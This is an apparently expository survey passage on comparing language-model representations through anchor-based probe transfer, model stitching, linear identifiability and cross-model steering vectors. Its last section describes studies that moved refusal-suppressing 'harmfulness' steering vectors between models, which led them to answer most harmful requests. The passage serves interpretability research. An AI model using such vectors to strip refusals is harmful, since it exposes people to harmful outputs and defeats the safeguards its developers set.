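With "The boys" and "The teacher" as anchors and each model's mean subtracted, "The boy" has cosines of −0.28 and 0.28 with the anchors in both model A and model B. In model C, the cosines are 0.97 and −0.97. Anchor coordinates stay the same when a model's activations are rotated, but can change when the activations are stretched along one direction. A probe that transfers through these coordinates is therefore evidence about how the activations are arranged relative to each other. The map itself can't overfit to the second model, because no weights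 are fitted to that model.

Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they didn't need to match layers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so an ordinary probe can be moved directly between them. On multiple-choice questions, probes moved this way had an average AUROC of 48.0, about the same as guessing, while probes on 300 anchor coordinates reached 94.0.

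The ordinary probes use one layer and the anchored probes use all of them, so the comparison varies both the anchoring and the number of layers. Within a single model, ordinary probes did about equally well on one layer as on all layers, so the extra layers probably don't explain the difference.

The 94.0 is an average over two tasks: 99.3 for predicting which option the model was about to choose, and 88.7 for predicting which option was correct. The second task may partly reduce to the first, because when a model usually answers correctly, predicting its choice usually identifies the correct option. In the wider study of six models, the transferred probes' success at finding the correct option was almost perfectly rank-correlated with the receiving model's accuracy (0.976). Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of one set of two-option questions correctly, and probes from other models scored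 46.4 on it, although a probe trained on its own activations did well. One would expect these results if the transferred probes were mostly detecting the model's choice.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the target model contains the information it was trained to detect. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 78.7. The model therefore contained the information, but arranged it in a way the transferred probe could not use.

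To test the shared arrangement more directly, Bakker and Louizos tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only the distances between anchors within each model, without using any known pairs. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. For models from different families, they matched 10.3% on one dataset and 5.3% on the other. This is good evidence that the arrangements have something in common. But agreement between the anchor distances barely predicted how well a probe would transfer (rank correlation 0.146), and linear CKA was not a reliable predictor either.

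### Rebuilding a direction in a new model

Anchors can also carry a direction back into a model's own coordinates. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, did this for ten contrasts, including refusal, sentiment and mathematics. Let $\hat A_m$ be the matrix of model *m*'s centred anchor activations, each scaled to length 1. They computed a concept direction $v_m$ in several source models, converted each to anchor coordinates as $\hat A_m v_m$, and averaged the results into one vector *c*. For a new model *u*, the rebuilt direction is

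$$\hat v_u=\hat A_u^\top c .$$

This step is not an exact inverse, because converting a direction to anchor coordinates and back within one model multiplies it by $\hat A^\top\hat A$, which stretches it along the directions in which the anchors vary most. If the anchors vary nine times as much along one axis as along another, the direction (1, 1) becomes (9, 1), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the original. The distortion is worst for concepts that vary little among the anchors.

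In anchor coordinates, directions for the same contrast had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, but 0.19 between Gemma and these four. With each of the four held out in turn, a classifier trained on the other three identified which of the ten contrasts a prompt came from 83% of the time. Probes for single contrasts had an average AUROC of 0.95.

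For several contrasts, the positive and negative examples came from different datasets, such as toxic online comments and news stories for toxicity. Probes for toxicity and mathematics scored about 100, but telling the datasets apart may have been enough to get those scores. When both sides came from the same dataset, sentiment scored 88 and anger against joy scored 77, though refusal still reached 95.

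Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise the cosine between families, which inflates the 0.79. Computing that cosine requires each model's own directions, so they seem to have used labelled examples even from the model treated as new.

Gemma's results show another way a map can fail. The ten-way classifier correctly labelled only 1% of Gemma's mathematics prompts, yet a probe for mathematics alone had an AUROC of 97. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it barely changes when every score shifts by a similar amount, but such a shift can move prompts across a classifier's fixed boundaries.

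### Matching individual heads and coordinates

A stricter test is whether individual parts of two models correspond one to one. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, for truthfulness. A head's score is the accuracy of a probe that uses the head's output to separate truthful answers from made-up ones. Scores in Vicuna-7B correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those in models fine-tuned from it, even when the probes used different datasets. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08.

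Choi and colleagues conclude that separately trained models don't share truthful heads. However, their correlation pairs heads by position, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models with equivalent heads in different orders could have a low correlation. Matching the heads first would raise the correlation even if the scores were unrelated, so the matching needs its own held-out data and shuffled baseline.

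The coordinates of the residual stream are slightly less arbitrary than the order of heads. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if RMSNorm's learned factors are not merged into the neighbouring weights, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the model exactly are ones that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. This gives some reason to expect training to treat the axes differently from other directions. Yet when Sweeney matched the coordinates of separately pretrained models one to one, the full match predicted new activations worse than a constant, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable partners. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly kept their coordinates, so they may need no map, and their similarity is not evidence of convergence.

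de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special the axes are. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation again on new sentences. It averaged 0.27. After a random rotation of one model's axes, it was still 0.25. The drop was tiny but occurred in all 12 pairs of models, and the best possible rotation scored higher than the original axes.

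The rotated baseline shows that almost all of the 0.27 correlation between matched coordinates comes from picking the best of many candidates in two similarly arranged spaces. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that individual neurons correspond.

### Why a linear map might exist

There is a mathematical reason to expect a linear map between some models, at least at the last layer. A language model turns its final activation *f*(*x*) into probabilities by taking the dot product with an output vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y*:

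$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}} .$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof compares two tokens, *a* and *b*. Dividing their probabilities cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

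$$(g_1(a)-g_1(b))^\top f_1(x)=(g_2(a)-g_2(b))^\top f_2(x).$$

If the activations have *M* dimensions, choose *M* pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and make these vectors the columns of matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$. The *M* equations together say that $L_1^\top f_1(x)=L_2^\top f_2(x)$, and therefore

$$f_1(x)=(L_1^\top)^{-1}L_2^\top f_2(x).$$

The same matrix works for every input. Finding enough independent pairs is easy when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

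The theorem covers only the final activations of models with the same width and the same tokens. It allows any invertible linear map, so it gives no reason to expect a rotation. It therefore doesn't explain why rotations work in the middle layers of the Goldfish models, which don't share a vocabulary.

It also requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee nearly linear relations. Here "nearly identical" means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is small.

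Their construction can be illustrated with four outputs in two dimensions. In the first model, the output vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" point east, north, west and south. In the second, they point east, west, north and south. All have length 10, and the activation for each input has length 1 and points the same way as the correct output vector. Both models give the correct answer a probability of about 99.99%, and the divergence between them is about 0.0005. But no linear map turns the first model's activations into the second's. The activations for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second. Lengthening the output vectors can make the divergence as small as desired without changing the activations.

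The models differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong answers. For a cat, the first model gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 20,000 and "car" about 1 in 500 million, while the second swaps the two. The divergence weights each difference by the answer's probability, so these differences barely affect it. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance based on logarithms of probability ratios, which is sensitive to them. They prove that when two models are close by that measure, their representations must be close to linearly related.

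They also found image classifiers with similar accuracy and clearly dissimilar representations, so the problem isn't limited to constructed examples. It may be milder for language models, because most texts have several plausible next words, and predicting well requires getting their relative probabilities right. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations.

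## Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one model's later layers can use another model's activations, which a similarity score does not test. A trained map joins the two models, so a good result is easy to overinterpret. In image classifiers, such a map has made even random noise look compatible with a trained network.

### Joining two models

Researchers cut one model (the sender) after some layer and another (the receiver) after some layer, and freeze all the weights of both. Between the cuts they place a small map, usually affine, that turns each of the sender's activations into a vector of the receiver's width. They train only this map. Then they run new inputs through the sender's first layers, the map and the receiver's remaining layers, and compare the loss with the receiver's own:

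$$\text{stitching penalty}=L(\text{stitched model})-L(\text{receiver}).$$

A penalty of zero means that the receiver works as well with the converted activations as with its own.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way of comparing networks, also using image classifiers. They argued that it avoids some weaknesses of CKA. For example, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard them. In one comparison between a self-supervised network and an ordinary one, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points of accuracy. The penalty can also be negative. Accuracy improved when Bansal and colleagues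 replaced the early layers of a classifier trained on 10,000 images with those of one trained on 25,000.

The penalty depends on how the receiver uses the activations, but not on how the sender does. Models A and D from the earlier example have identical activations, but D's later layers ignore grammatical number. Stitching D into A with a map that changes nothing gives a penalty of zero, because the stitched model never runs D's later layers. Stitching A into D also gives a penalty of zero, because the stitched model is exactly as bad at number as D. Neither penalty shows that only A uses number. Comparing the stitched model's outputs with both the sender's and the receiver's would reveal the difference.

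### What the map is trained to match

Researchers have trained stitches towards four different targets.

| Target | What the map should reproduce | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | The correct answers, such as image labels or the actual next tokens | Task loss matching, or hard label matching |
| The receiver's outputs | The probabilities the receiver gives when it processes the input itself | Soft label matching |
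| Activations at the cut | The receiver's own activation for the same input | Direct matching |
| Later internal states | The receiver's own activations at the cut and at the layers after it | Functional latent alignment |

The first two targets are lenient, because any activation will do if it leads to the right output. Direct matching is stricter. It is the ordinary regression described in the previous section, and it counts errors in every direction equally, even directions that the later layers ignore. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, proposed functional latent alignment as a compromise. If $h_l$ is the receiver's own activation at layer *l* and $\hat h_l$ is the stitched model's, the map minimises the average of

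$$\sum_{l} C_l\,\frac{\lVert \hat h_l-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert},$$

where the weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and *l* runs from the cut to the second-to-last layer. An error at the cut that the next layers ignore then costs little, while one that they amplify costs a lot.

### Stitching language models within one family

Chen and colleagues stitched together a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They fitted affine maps in both directions by direct matching on web text, with a penalty if the two maps did not undo each other. They fixed the cut in the smaller model near the middle (later for Gemma) and cut the larger one at the layer with the highest SVCCA score. The table gives the loss on new text, with percentages relative to the receiver.

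| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. The 39% increase for Gemma means that this probability is typically about 2.5 times lower than in the 9B model alone, and the 8.3% increase means that it is about 1.2 times lower than in the 2B model.

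Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original models' performance and say that the smaller model is the bottleneck. This fits the GPT-2 result, where stitching the small model into the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's loss. But all six stitched models did worse than the smaller model alone, and for Gemma the gap was as large as 0.76 (a loss of 3.28 against 2.52). Some of the loss must therefore come from the stitching itself.

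The maps still carry over much of the information the receivers need, since guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. A stitch from an untrained sender would be a more informative baseline, but the table of losses doesn't include one. An untrained model's activations still depend on its input tokens, and a trained receiver might predict a fair amount from those activations alone.

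Converting the smaller model's activations to the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of similarity, because a wider space can hold narrower activations without losing information and the maps were trained to undo each other.

### Transferring autoencoders and probes

The same maps can move interpretability tools between models. To use a small model's sparse autoencoder on a larger model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activation into the small model's activation space, apply the autoencoder, and map the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the large model.

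Without further training, the transferred autoencoders did much worse than the originals did on their own models. They left 42% of the variance unexplained for Gemma, compared with 21% for the original, 39% compared with 11% for GPT-2, and 52% compared with 17% for Pythia. This is partly because a transferred autoencoder can detect and write features only within a subspace whose dimension is at most the small model's width.

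The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for training. An autoencoder for Pythia-160m that started from them needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance. That figure includes the computation for the stitch but not for training the small model's autoencoder. Chen and colleagues estimate that fully training an autoencoder takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the small model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large one. Training the small model's autoencoder just to speed up the large one's would therefore use more computation than it saved.

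Chen and colleagues also transferred probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m on eight classification tasks. The transferred probes on whole activations were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Those on a few autoencoder features beat chance on most tasks, but did poorly on tasks involving programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

Chen and colleagues found that structural features in GPT-2 transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. To tell the two apart, they rewrote sentences to change their content but keep their structure. They called a feature structural if it was active for every version and semantic otherwise. One feature that reduces an attention head's focus on the first token in GPT-2 small had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 medium. This is better evidence that both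 models use the feature in the same way than a matching direction would be, although the transferred feature also had the opposite effect elsewhere in the larger model.

### Steering towards another language

In the steering test, Chen and colleagues checked whether a transferred vector could make a Gemma model answer English prompts in another language. For each of 20 languages, they subtracted the mean activation on English text from the mean on its translation. They then counted how many of 163 responses were in the target language. Without steering, almost none were. The table gives the percentages for some of the languages.

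| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Over all 20 languages, the 2B model averaged 54% with its own vectors and 29% with transferred ones. The 9B model averaged 32% and 22%. Transferred vectors did almost as well as the model's own in some languages, such as German, but failed in others, such as Czech.

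The French result for the 9B model is odd, because the transferred vector worked far better than the model's own. The same is true for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Something probably went wrong with the 9B model's own vectors or with the steering strength. Chen and colleagues also report the ratio of transferred to original performance, capped at 1, so these four languages count as perfect transfers. The ratio isn't informative for them, because the model's own vectors worked on less than a tenth of the prompts.

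Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. The map was trained on web text, so it may have had too few examples to learn the Greek or Czech directions. The failures may therefore reflect the map's training data more than a difference between the models. Retraining the map on multilingual text could test this. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem in another experiment, where vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Those vectors came from chat prompts, which contain special tokens that were absent from the map's training data.

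In all three pairs, both models come from the same family, use the same tokenizer and were trained on similar data. The results therefore don't show whether models from different developers could be stitched as easily.

### Stitching across families

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) stitched a version of Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, to a version of RWKV-4, a recurrent model that carries information between tokens in a fixed-size state. Instead of an affine map, they used small neural networks trained on paired activations and never on the task. On new text, the networks' predictions from RWKV's activations explained 56% of the variance in Pythia's, and predictions in the other direction explained 59%. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of the test tokens, the predictions were worse than using the mean.

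A model made of Pythia's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27 answered multiple-choice science questions about as well as RWKV alone. No combination matched Pythia alone, and the stitched models were much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which differed from the text used to train the map.

Replacing the neural networks with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points when Pythia was the receiver, but changed it by at most 3.4 points when RWKV was. The two models have the same tokenizer, depth and width, and were pretrained on the same text collection. Kotama and colleagues chose them for that reason and say the result doesn't show a shared general meaning space.

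*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that affine maps between the final activations of separately trained language models preserved performance on classification and sometimes on text generation. Transfer depended on how compatible the tokenizers were and worked better from stronger models to weaker ones. But the effect was confined to the last one or two layers, and the paper concludes that it is not evidence of shared reasoning. Roeder and colleagues' theorem also concerns only the last layer.

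This is compatible with the success of rotations between the middle layers of the Goldfish models. Finding a sentence's translation only requires the translation's activation to be closer to the sentence's than about 1,000 others are, while running the receiver's remaining layers requires much more detail.

### Successful stitches between unrelated models

The main criticism of stitching comes from experiments on image classifiers. In 2022, *Model Stitching* reported an early sign of the problem, unexpectedly high accuracy when stitching small networks. Smith, Mannering and Marcu then built models that they knew relied on different information in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025).

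One experiment used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to recognise the colour while the digit varied at random. The stitch was trained on images where colour and digit always went together, so either one gave the right answer. The colour network could be stitched into the digit network at every layer tested, and the stitched model was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks would count as similar.

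The colour network might have kept some information about shape without using it. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by using plain coloured images with no digits and a receiver trained only on grey digits. The stitched model classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits. They also replaced the sender with random noise, made by scattering points around one random vector for each class. When they stitched this noise into a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accuracy was 97% to 100% from the third block of layers onwards, compared with the network's 76% on real photographs. In the first two blocks, accuracy with the noise was less than 5%.

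Most of this follows from the same algebra as the argument against CCA. A linear map can move the centres of ten linearly independent clusters onto those of the receiver's own ten classes, in any order. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked well in the later layers. The map works as long as the sender's clusters are well separated, whatever they represent.

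In the most striking of these experiments, the stitch and the receiver were trained on different tasks. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from normal practice, but they needed it to rule out leaked information. The colour and digit experiment doesn't have this limitation.

The argument is weaker for stitches that predict the next token. With tens of thousands of possible tokens and correct probabilities that depend on the context, the map can't succeed just by moving a few clusters. But the argument applies almost unchanged to a stitch tested on a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a request is harmful, because two separate clusters in the sender are enough for the stitch to succeed.

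### Activations the receiver never normally sees

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) traced part of the problem to the training target. They trained ten small ResNets with 8 blocks each and ten small vision transformers with 12, all as image classifiers, and stitched every layer to every other, both within and between networks of the same design. A reasonable measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself, and ideally match it to the layer in the same position in another network. The table shows how often each method did so.

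| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Same position, ResNet | Same position, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on task loss | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch trained by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When stitches were trained on task loss, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Many stitches between distant layers were almost as accurate as the receiving model, so small differences in accuracy may have determined which layer scored highest. Such high accuracy between distant layers also means that the score can't distinguish similar layers from dissimilar ones.

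To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer receives from ordinary images. In most cases, the detector could separate the activations produced by task-loss stitches from normal ones almost perfectly. The maps had produced unusual vectors that happened to make the receiver give the right answer. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself, although the map initially changed nothing.

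Direct matching avoided this problem, because whenever it gave a high score, the detector classified the activations it produced as normal. It also did well on Ding and colleagues' tests of whether a measure tracks changes in probe accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. Every method still had difficulty matching the transformer's layers across networks, a task where guessing would be right 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained their language-model stitches by direct matching, so the earlier criticism doesn't directly apply to them.

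### Different cues and the choice of target

Direct matching doesn't solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures with a coloured pixel that indicated the correct class. With all four training targets, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, the second network looked highly compatible with the first in the deep layers. In a second experiment, they added such pixels only to the images used to train the stitch. Neither network had been trained on such pixels, yet the stitch learned to use them with every target.

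Their remedy changes the training images instead of the target. For each image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation at the cut is almost the same as for the original. They train the stitch on these artificial images and test it on normal ones. If the sender relies on one pixel, an artificial image may contain little else that is recognisable. The receiver will then respond differently to it than to the original, so a map trained to reproduce the response to the artificial image will fail on normal images. Training on the correct labels doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't use the receiver's own response.

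With this change, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance for the other three targets. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that none of those three was clearly best. Functional latent alignment generally gave higher agreement than direct matching, and matching the receiver's outputs gave the map more freedom to use unfamiliar cues.

The test may be too strict for some purposes. Agreement also fell, though less sharply, between networks that differed only in their random seed, so part of a low score can come from how networks respond to images that never occur in practice. Making two texts that a language model represents identically would be harder than making two such images, because tokens can't change gradually the way pixels can.

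### A result about one task

A theoretical result from 2026 describes what the penalty measures. Almudévar and Ortega consider a limited set of readers, namely the receiver's later layers used either directly or after one of the permitted maps. They define usable conditional information as what such a reader can learn about the task from the receiver's activations beyond what it can learn from the sender's. They prove that this quantity equals the stitching penalty of the best permitted map, or zero if the penalty is negative:

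$$I(\text{receiver}\to\text{task}\mid\text{sender})=\max\big(0,\ L(\text{stitched model})-L(\text{receiver})\big).$$

A low penalty therefore means that the sender contains everything the receiver needs for this task, given these maps. The sender may contain much more, so showing that two models have the same information about the task requires stitching in both directions. Among 12,459 pairs of layers in 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, the two directions often gave quite different results.

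Almudévar and Ortega also prove that a perfect stitch for a detailed task is good enough for any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed task's answers. In their experiments, activations from classifiers trained on 100 categories looked more similar when the task was to sort the same images into 20 broad groups. Stitches often succeeded even when neither representation could be reconstructed well from the other, because a task may need only a small part of the information.

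Predicting the next token is a very detailed task, which makes it a demanding test for a stitch, but the loss is averaged over all tokens, so a single concept may hardly affect it. If a concept matters for one token in 1,000 and losing it raises the loss on that token by 2, the average loss rises by 0.002, less than 0.1% of Gemma-2-9B's loss. An overall increase in loss of 8%, or even 1%, therefore can't show whether the stitch preserved a particular concept. Testing for grammatical number, for instance, would require measuring the loss on verbs that have to agree with their subjects.

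### What a success or failure shows

A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations contain enough information for the task and that the chosen kind of map can convert it into a form the receiver's later layers can process. It doesn't show that the sender uses the information or that the two models rely on the same features of the input.

Stitching can fail because the sender lacks the information, because it arranges the information in a way the map can't convert, or because the map had too little training or unsuitable data. Smith and colleagues therefore consider failures ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity think that a failure of task-loss stitching is useful evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, because any activations that let the receiver do the task would have counted as success. That seems right if training the map for longer and from a different starting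 point doesn't help.

The capacity of the map affects both outcomes. If an affine map fails and a small neural network succeeds, the information is present but arranged differently. But a map with enough capacity may solve part of the task itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compared three kinds of map between large vision models. A small neural network generally did best and a linear map did worse. The most flexible map, which could also combine information from different parts of the image, often did worse than the small network. A penalty is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the map and its training.

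A stitch from an untrained sender measures how well the map and the receiver can perform without anything the sender has learned. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes it as a measure of unwanted learning. In Bansal and colleagues' image classifiers, the penalty for an untrained sender was high, especially for late cuts. It is smaller for early cuts, where most of the receiver's layers remain. The stitch of 5 Pythia layers to 27 RWKV layers has an early cut, so its good accuracy would be more informative if compared with that of the same stitch from an untrained Pythia.

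An untrained receiver is also a useful control. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) fed features from a network trained on ImageNet into a randomly initialised face classifier, and accuracy was only 3% below that of a trained receiver. The task was easy, since always giving the most common answer would have scored about 12% below the trained receiver, but the untrained receiver had learned nothing that the sender's features could match.

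## Moving steering vectors between models

Researchers have moved steering vectors between several pairs of language models and changed the second model's output in the intended way. This is better evidence than a high similarity score that two models use a concept similarly, because it tests how the vector affects the receiving model. But few of these studies checked whether a different transferred vector would have worked just as well. The study that checked most carefully got different results for different models.

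### The test and its controls

A researcher computes a concept direction in the sender, maps it into the receiver's activation space, adds it there and measures the change in output. Only the matrix part of the map applies to a direction. If the map turns an activation *x* into *xW* + *b*, the difference between two class means becomes

$$(\mu_+W+b)-(\mu_-W+b)=(\mu_+-\mu_-)W,$$

so the constant shift cancels.

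In the earlier example, rotating model A's plural vector gave (0, 4, 0), and adding this to model B's "The boy" gave "The boys". Model A's direction from "boy" to "teacher" is (0, 3, 0), which the same rotation maps to (0, 0, 3). Adding this second vector to model B's "The boy" gives "The teacher" and leaves the plural detector at 1. The second vector is a specificity control, because if it had raised the plural detector as much as the first did, the first vector's effect would not have been evidence about plurals.

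| Compare the transferred vector with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No vector | Whether the output changes at all |
| A random vector of equal length | Whether the direction matters, or any disturbance of this size would do |
| The receiver's own vector for the concept | How much of the achievable effect survives the transfer |
| A transferred vector for another concept | Whether the effect is specific to this concept |
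| A transferred vector from another input | Whether the effect depends on this input or only on the type of answer |

Mapping a steering vector into another model changes its length, so researchers need to compare vectors at equal lengths or test each one at several strengths. Least-squares maps tend to shrink vectors, so a transferred vector may look weak only because it is short.

### Maps fitted on the concept's own examples

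In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved vectors for eleven concepts, including harmfulness, happiness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, among Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they fitted a linear map by least squares on the same example texts that had produced the vector. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to none of 50 harmful requests without steering, and to 96% of them with either its own harmfulness vector or one moved from either of the other models.

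Simple algebra predicts this close match. Let *X* and *Y* hold the sender's and receiver's activations for the *n* example texts. A difference between class means is a weighted sum of rows, with positive weights for texts that express the concept and negative weights for the rest. If the row vector *a* holds the weights, the sender's direction is *aX* and the receiver's own direction is *aY*. When the rows of *X* are linearly independent, least squares finds a matrix *T* with *XT* = *Y* exactly, and therefore

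$$(aX)T=a(XT)=aY.$$

The transferred vector is then identical to the receiver's own, whatever the two models have learned. Huang and colleagues had between 128 and 1,000 examples per concept, or at most 2,000 texts if each example is a pair, while their models have at least 3,584 dimensions. For four concepts they used a principal component instead of a difference between means, but this is also a weighted sum of activations, so the map still returns the same weighted sum of the receiver's activations. The results fit this explanation, since every transferred vector came within 2.1 percentage points of the receiver's own on two-option questions about seven of the concepts.

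The same problem affects their finding that a weak model can steer a strong one. Qwen2-0.5B's own harmfulness vector made it give harmful answers at most 54% of the time, but the same vector, mapped into Qwen2-7B, raised the larger model's rate to nearly 90%. The researchers again fitted the map on the concept's examples, so the mapped vector was probably very close to the one they would have extracted from Qwen2-7B directly.

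A fairer test used a map fitted on examples of a different concept. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers with each kind of map. Where it gives two figures, they are for vectors from the two other models.

| Receiver | No vector | Own vector | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
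| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

The average fell from 94% to 51%, still far above the unsteered rate. This is the study's best evidence that the models share something beyond the fitted examples. The 51% figure may understate the similarity, because a map fitted on a few hundred texts deletes any part of the vector outside the span of those texts' activations.

Results for the other concepts were less consistent. Huang and colleagues say that steering with such maps failed in 17 of 216 cases, but their table contains 108 comparisons with the unsteered model, and the score moved the wrong way in 22 of them. Eighteen of those 22 involved open-ended answers scored by GPT-4o mini. With maps fitted on the same concept, the score moved the wrong way in ten cases.

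Huang and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they added the vector without mapping it, which was possible between the two Llama models because they have the same width. In the other, they used a matrix of random numbers as the map. In both, the models chose between the two options roughly at random. But the reported distances between matrices suggest that the random entries had a variance of about 1, which would make the mapped vector about 60 times as long as the original. A vector that long would probably disrupt any model, so the test still needs a random control with a vector of equal length.

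This control also shows that a higher score doesn't prove that steering worked. Without steering, Qwen2-7B gave a probability of 9% to answers that favour cooperation with other AI systems over human interests. Its own vector raised this to 11%, while the random maps raised it to about 50%, but with those maps the model was only guessing.

Huang and colleagues tried to explain why a map can work for concepts it wasn't fitted on. They compared maps fitted on different concepts and found them much closer to each other than to a random matrix. If the random matrix had much larger entries, this would be true of almost any two fitted maps. They also never tested whether a transferred vector for one concept affects another, so they can't rule out that other concepts' vectors would also have produced harmful answers.

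### Maps fitted on ordinary text

Fitting the map on general text avoids building the receiving model's own vector into it. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that an affine map relates the activations of models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They fitted such a map for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of web text and other documents, adding conversations for chat models.

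Bello and colleagues contrast this with concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who fitted their maps on the same data as their steering vectors. According to Bello and colleagues, that work mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Success with a nonlinear map is harder to interpret because the map can turn the same steering vector into different changes, depending on the activation the vector is added to. It would therefore not show that the concept has a single corresponding direction in the receiver.

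In their main test, Bello and colleagues used 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts to make a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. They added it at a range of strengths, and GPT-4.1 rated each response as harmless or harmful. The transferred vector worked about as well as one made in the receiving model. But there were only 15 responses at each strength, so the standard error of the harmful response rate can be as high as 13 percentage points, and the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

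The comparisons were with no steering and with the receiving model's own vector, but not with a random vector. That omission matters less for this outcome than it would for others, because a random vector might make a model incoherent but is less likely to make it write a usable answer to a harmful request. A comparison with a transferred vector for a different concept would still have been informative.

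Their formula for mapping a vector also adds the map's constant shift, which should cancel. If the shift is large, it makes all transferred vectors resemble one another. Suppose two mapped directions are perpendicular and have length 3, and the shift has length 4 and is perpendicular to both. Adding the shift gives the two vectors a cosine of 0.64 instead of 0. Part of the steering effect could then come from the shift, which is unrelated to the concept. Comparing two transferred concepts would reveal this, but comparing one of them with no steering would not.

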